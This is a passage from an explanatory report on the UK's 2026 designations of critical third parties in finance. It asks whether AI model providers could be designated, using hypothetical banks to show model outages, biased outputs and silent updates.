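Breeden commented on the designations in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), a joint statement by the regulators. She said that critical third parties "can introduce new forms of systemic risk" as financial institutions rely on them more. She also said that oversight would ensure these dependencies were managed, though she did not say it would reduce them.

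### What designation does not do

Designation does not authorise a supplier as regulators authorise a bank. Angus McFadyen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says in *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* that "CTPs are under oversight, not supervision." For example, the regulators can ask a cloud provider for evidence that it is financially sound, but they do not impose detailed capital requirements on it.

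Designation also does not limit concentration. No rule caps how many banks a supplier may serve or requires a bank to use two suppliers. The regulators do not regard concentration as harmful in every case. They aim to make failures at a large provider rarer and less damaging, but many firms remain exposed to the same failure.

Designation could even increase concentration if banks took it as a seal of approval, since they might reasonably think a cloud provider overseen by three regulators was safer than a rival that wasn't. The regulators wrote in PS16/24 that designation does not make a supplier "inherently more resilient or better suited" to a firm than an undesignated rival. In a July letter to MPs, quoted by HSF Kramer, the Treasury likewise said that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services. The rules also govern how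 suppliers may refer to their designation in public.

Firms gain no legal protection from choosing a designated supplier. A bank must still assess the supplier before signing, plan for its failure and prepare a way to leave, and its board and senior managers remain accountable if the arrangement goes wrong. If the regulators find a serious fault in a designated supplier's service, each bank normally has to decide for itself what to do, unless the regulators restrict the service.

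These rules remove the legal excuse for relying on a designated supplier, but banks still have some commercial reason to choose one. A designated supplier must give its customers test results and yearly self-assessments that a smaller rival may not offer, so a bank can check it more easily. Choosing it may be sensible for that bank, but if many banks do the same, the financial system will depend more heavily on the suppliers that the Treasury has already judged critical.

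## Whether AI companies could be designated, and what that would leave uncovered

The four companies the Treasury designated in July 2026 are best known to banks as cloud providers. The Treasury could in principle add a company that mainly sells AI models, but designating it would not necessarily protect a bank from a model that gives bad answers. MPs have concentrated on getting AI companies designated, while Breeden has also asked what designation would not cover.

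### The Treasury Committee's demand

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, opened an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025. Its chair, Dame Meg Hillier, wrote to Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI about their role, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK Treasury Committee challenges industry giants over AI for financial services roles*. The Committee published the inquiry's report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, on 20 January 2026. The MPs accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to serious harm. They wanted the Treasury to designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of 2026, and the FPC to use its power to make recommendations to the Treasury if progress was too slow.

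Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She rejected the "wait and see" description and listed the Bank's work on AI, including its 2023 principles for managing model risk, its surveys of firms and its meetings with their risk officers. She wrote that an AI supplier could become a critical third party if a failure or disruption of its services would pose risks to financial stability. She did not name a company or say that the FPC would use its power of recommendation, but she said it would continue to monitor how well the regime reduced systemic risk.

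The Committee published her letter on 16 April together with replies from the FCA and the Treasury. The Treasury was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Treasury also disputed that the overall framework was ineffective (Wiles, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026).

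According to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*, Hillier thought the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". She complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable". Her complaint about delay was fair, since the regulators' rules had been in force for more than a year and did not yet bind any supplier.

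She welcomed the July designations and said "there may come a time" when the government had to consider designating specific AI firms, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #5* (2026), a newsletter on who controls Britain's technology. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that the Committee wanted the issue monitored closely as firms used more AI. This was a softer position than in January, when the MPs had set a December deadline for designating both AI and cloud providers.

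### Nine designations, none of them mainly for AI models

On 17 November the Treasury designated five more companies: BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine companies now designated mainly develops AI models, so by early December the Treasury had acted on the Committee's demand to designate cloud providers but not on its demand to designate AI specialists.

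The November round makes it easier to imagine a model provider on the list, because two of the five entities named, Bloomberg L.P. and BlackRock Financial Management, Inc., are American. In July the Treasury had named European and British subsidiaries, and Information Matters argued that UK regulators had no power over the American parents. The November designations show that being American does not by itself rule out designation, although designation cannot force a developer to keep selling to British banks.

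BlackRock is also the closest case so far to a model provider. Investment firms use its Aladdin platform to manage their portfolios and measure their risks. They need Aladdin to be online, but they also need its calculations to be right, just as a bank using a foundation model needs its answers to be sound.

The European Union has gone no further than Britain in designating AI companies. European supervisors listed 19 companies in November 2025, and the total was still 19 in July 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. They include cloud providers, telecoms and data-centre operators, IT consultancies and sellers of financial data. The list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is AI models.

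Still, Amazon, Google and Microsoft both develop foundation models and rent out computers, and all three have companies on both lists. Of the six groups Hillier wrote to, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have no designated company in the UK.

### The case for waiting

In April 2026, the FPC gave the best argument against early designation. As Breeden summarised it in her letter, the evidence suggested that firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that would present systemic risk. If banks mostly use a model to draft emails and summarise documents, it is hard to argue that its failure could threaten the financial system. Designating the model's provider would add costs for the company and take up regulators' time, with little gain in stability.

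The FPC also expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. If the regulators waited until banks relied on a model to release payments before starting the designation process, the first test results could take another eighteen months, six for the Treasury's process and twelve for the supplier's tests. Banks might have replaced the model by then, perhaps more than once.

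The statutory test allows earlier action because the Treasury doesn't have to show that a failure is likely. But the Treasury still has to judge how much a failure could damage the system, and a forecast that banks will soon depend on a model is weaker evidence than a record of the payments and loans that already depend on it. The regulators could shorten the delay by collecting that record now and deciding in advance what level of use would lead them to recommend designating a provider.

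### Three ways to obtain a model

How a bank gets its model affects whether the Treasury could designate the developer. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar, the imaginary banks from earlier, each use a foundation model to help decide who gets a loan. Ash buys its model directly from the developer. Birch gets the same model through a designated cloud provider. Cedar downloads a different model and runs it on its own machines.

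Ash's developer is the easiest to designate. It sells a service to a regulated firm, so the Treasury could apply the statutory test to it directly, based on how important the model was and which firms used it. Use in one bank's loan decisions would probably not be enough to meet the test, but use by most large mortgage lenders might be.

The regulators would also ask how quickly customers could switch. Ash's engineers might need only an afternoon to connect its software to a rival model. But before using that model on real applicants, Ash would have to check that it handled missing documents, unusual incomes and Ash's lending rules correctly, which could take weeks. The published documents don't specify how many customers, or how long a delay, would make a model provider critical.

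If the developer stored borrower data from Ash and other banks, the regulators would also weigh the risk of a leak, which could damage confidence even if the model kept running.

Birch's case is less clear. The Treasury designates whole companies, as Regulation Tomorrow notes, but most of the duties would apply to a model hosted by a designated cloud provider only if that model counted as a systemic service. The published documents do not settle whether any hosted model does. Even if one did, the duties would fall on the cloud provider, not on the developer.

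It is also unclear how to count a developer's customers. A developer could have few direct contracts with banks even if hundreds of banks used its model through a cloud provider. Counting only direct contracts would make the developer look unimportant, although the Treasury could still consider the wider dependence when judging how much the service matters.

Birch may not know whose model its staff are using. According to Information Matters, Microsoft offers Anthropic's models within its own AI services, and in January 2026 it added them to the list of continuing data transfers out of its EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. A bank could therefore use a Microsoft product that relies on an Anthropic model without having signed a contract with Anthropic.

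**Cedar's developer would be the hardest to designate.** The test concerns a failure of a supplier's services, but Cedar runs its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. That copy would keep working if the developer went bankrupt. A paid support contract would look more like a service. It is unclear from the published documents whether releasing a free model file, or occasionally updating it, counts as a service.

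Cedar has some protection that the other two banks lack, because its model changes only when Cedar changes it and its staff can test the same version for as long as they like. But fifty banks could download the same file with the same hidden flaw, and the developer could not recall it. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by another committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for such irreversible releases among the gaps in AI regulation. Designating the developer would not close that gap, because no supplier controls the file once a bank has downloaded it.

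### When the model works but the answers are wrong

Even if the Treasury designated Ash's developer, this might not be enough, for reasons Breeden had already explained in Hong Kong. She said the regime deals with failure or operational disruption at a "critical node", a company on which much of the system depends. AI could create "a different kind of reliance", because a bank must ensure that a model it buys meets the same standards as one it builds itself. Breeden thought this might be hard with the most complex foundation models if the bank could not see how the model was designed or examine it properly.

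Ash's model might reject too many self-employed applicants because its training data included few of them. It would still be online and answer within a second, so no alarm would sound and the developer would have no outage to report. Ash could discover the problem by comparing rejection rates for different groups, but it couldn't inspect the training data to find the cause.

Now suppose the developer releases a new version overnight that assesses bank statements more strictly. Ash's approval rate falls, and its managers may spend weeks blaming the economy before they suspect the model. If Birch uses the same version, its lending tightens at the same time. Self-employed people find it harder to borrow from either bank, even though neither has decided to lend less to them.

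Breeden also asked what would happen if people successfully challenged AI decisions in court after several years and firms owed compensation on a large scale. An error in a shared model could expose many lenders to such claims at once.

Breeden connected the case for new rules to how banks use AI, especially in trading and in assessing their main risks. In the 2024 survey, she said, 16% of firms used AI to assess credit risk and another 19% planned to within three years. For algorithmic trading, 11% used it and another 9% planned to. These figures cover all AI, including simple models that banks build themselves, so they overstate how much firms used foundation models for such decisions. If that use became substantial, Breeden said, the authorities might have to reconsider the regulatory perimeter and whether some requirements should apply directly to model providers.

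A few months earlier, the FCA's *AI Update* of April 2024 had suggested a broader reading of the regime, in which the concept of services could cover data bias and the robustness of models, meaning how reliably they perform when conditions change. This is compatible with Breeden's view, because she was describing the problem the regime was designed for, while the FCA was describing how broadly its terms might apply. The final rules give the FCA's reading some support, because they treat a partial loss of quality as disruption. This reading is untested, since the Treasury has not yet designated a specialist model provider.

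Even on the broader reading, the duties would help more with some problems than with others:

| Problem | What designation could provide | What Ash would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The model goes offline | Tested recovery plans and warnings to customers | A fallback of its own |
| An update changes the answers | Testing before release and a plan to reverse the update | Tests on its own loan applications |
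| The training data was biased | Information for the regulators, who could order changes | Enough information to find and correct bad decisions |
| The same model makes many banks lend alike | A better view for the regulators | A way to learn what rival banks' models are doing |

The regime fits the first two problems best because each has a clear beginning, so a supplier can set a time limit for restoring a service or reversing an update. A time limit makes less sense for a bias that has been in the model since training. The provider may not even agree that anything is wrong, since it may have built the model for thousands of uses and only Ash knows what a good lending decision is for its own business.

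### Requirements for model providers

Breeden did not say what direct requirements might contain. They could require providers to give banks advance notice of updates and keep the old version available while banks test the new one. They could also require providers to describe the training data and known weaknesses in enough detail for a bank to design its own tests. Both requirements would address the problem she identified without making the provider responsible for each bank's decisions.

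The AI Consortium has been examining suppliers' updates and banks' limited visibility into the models they buy as part of its work on concentration. It is also studying how to make generative AI easier to explain. Breeden said in her April letter the Consortium would publish a report during 2026.

A taskforce of authorities and industry within the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group has already published a "Shared Responsibility Model" that sets a baseline for dividing security tasks between AI suppliers and financial firms. This could help Ash and its developer agree who protects the data they exchange, but it would not cover whether the model treats self-employed borrowers fairly.

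Firms have asked for clearer standards, though not necessarily for new laws. When the Bank and the FCA consulted them in 2022, respondents said training data lacked clear, widely applicable standards, and most agreed that practical guidance for senior managers would help. In its *Response to the Treasury Committee call for evidence* (2025), the banks' trade body, UK Finance, was content with an approach based on "guidance and outcomes" and led by existing regulators.

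A minimum standard would probably help small banks most. A global bank may be able to insist on advance notice of updates or a private briefing on how a model works, while a building society usually has to accept the standard contract. If every provider had to give every regulated customer the same basic information, a small lender could at least begin its own tests. But as with designation, firms might mistake a provider's compliance for official approval.

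Requirements could also come from outside financial regulation, since hospitals, retailers and government departments use the same models. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical comment piece by Smith (2026), the government proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026 that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A month later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified gaps in regulation, including the lack of statutory access to models, of independent checks on safety claims and of compulsory incident reporting.

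Such powers could give the state a better view of a model than any bank has. But inspectors testing whether the model could help with cyber attacks or weapons would not usually check how it assesses a mortgage application. Banks would benefit only if the inspectors also tested for errors that matter in lending and trading, or shared enough of their results for banks to run those tests themselves.

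### Competition and the choice of supplier

techUK puts more weight on competition. On 25 November 2026 it launched a paper on how greater competition and choice of supplier in AI and cloud computing could support growth in financial services, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). Choice could also make the system more stable. If banks spread their business over more models, an error in one would affect fewer of them, and a provider that refused to explain its updates would risk losing customers.

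Competition has limits as a remedy, however, because training costs favour a few large developers, and rival models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes. techUK also represents the suppliers, who have an interest in a remedy that imposes no new requirements on them.

Having a choice of suppliers also doesn't remove the need for information. If Ash can't find out why its current model rejects self-employed applicants, it will struggle to tell whether a rival model would treat them better. It can compare both models' results on past applications and keep the second ready in case the first fails. But it has to pay for both, and test each one again whenever its developer releases an update.
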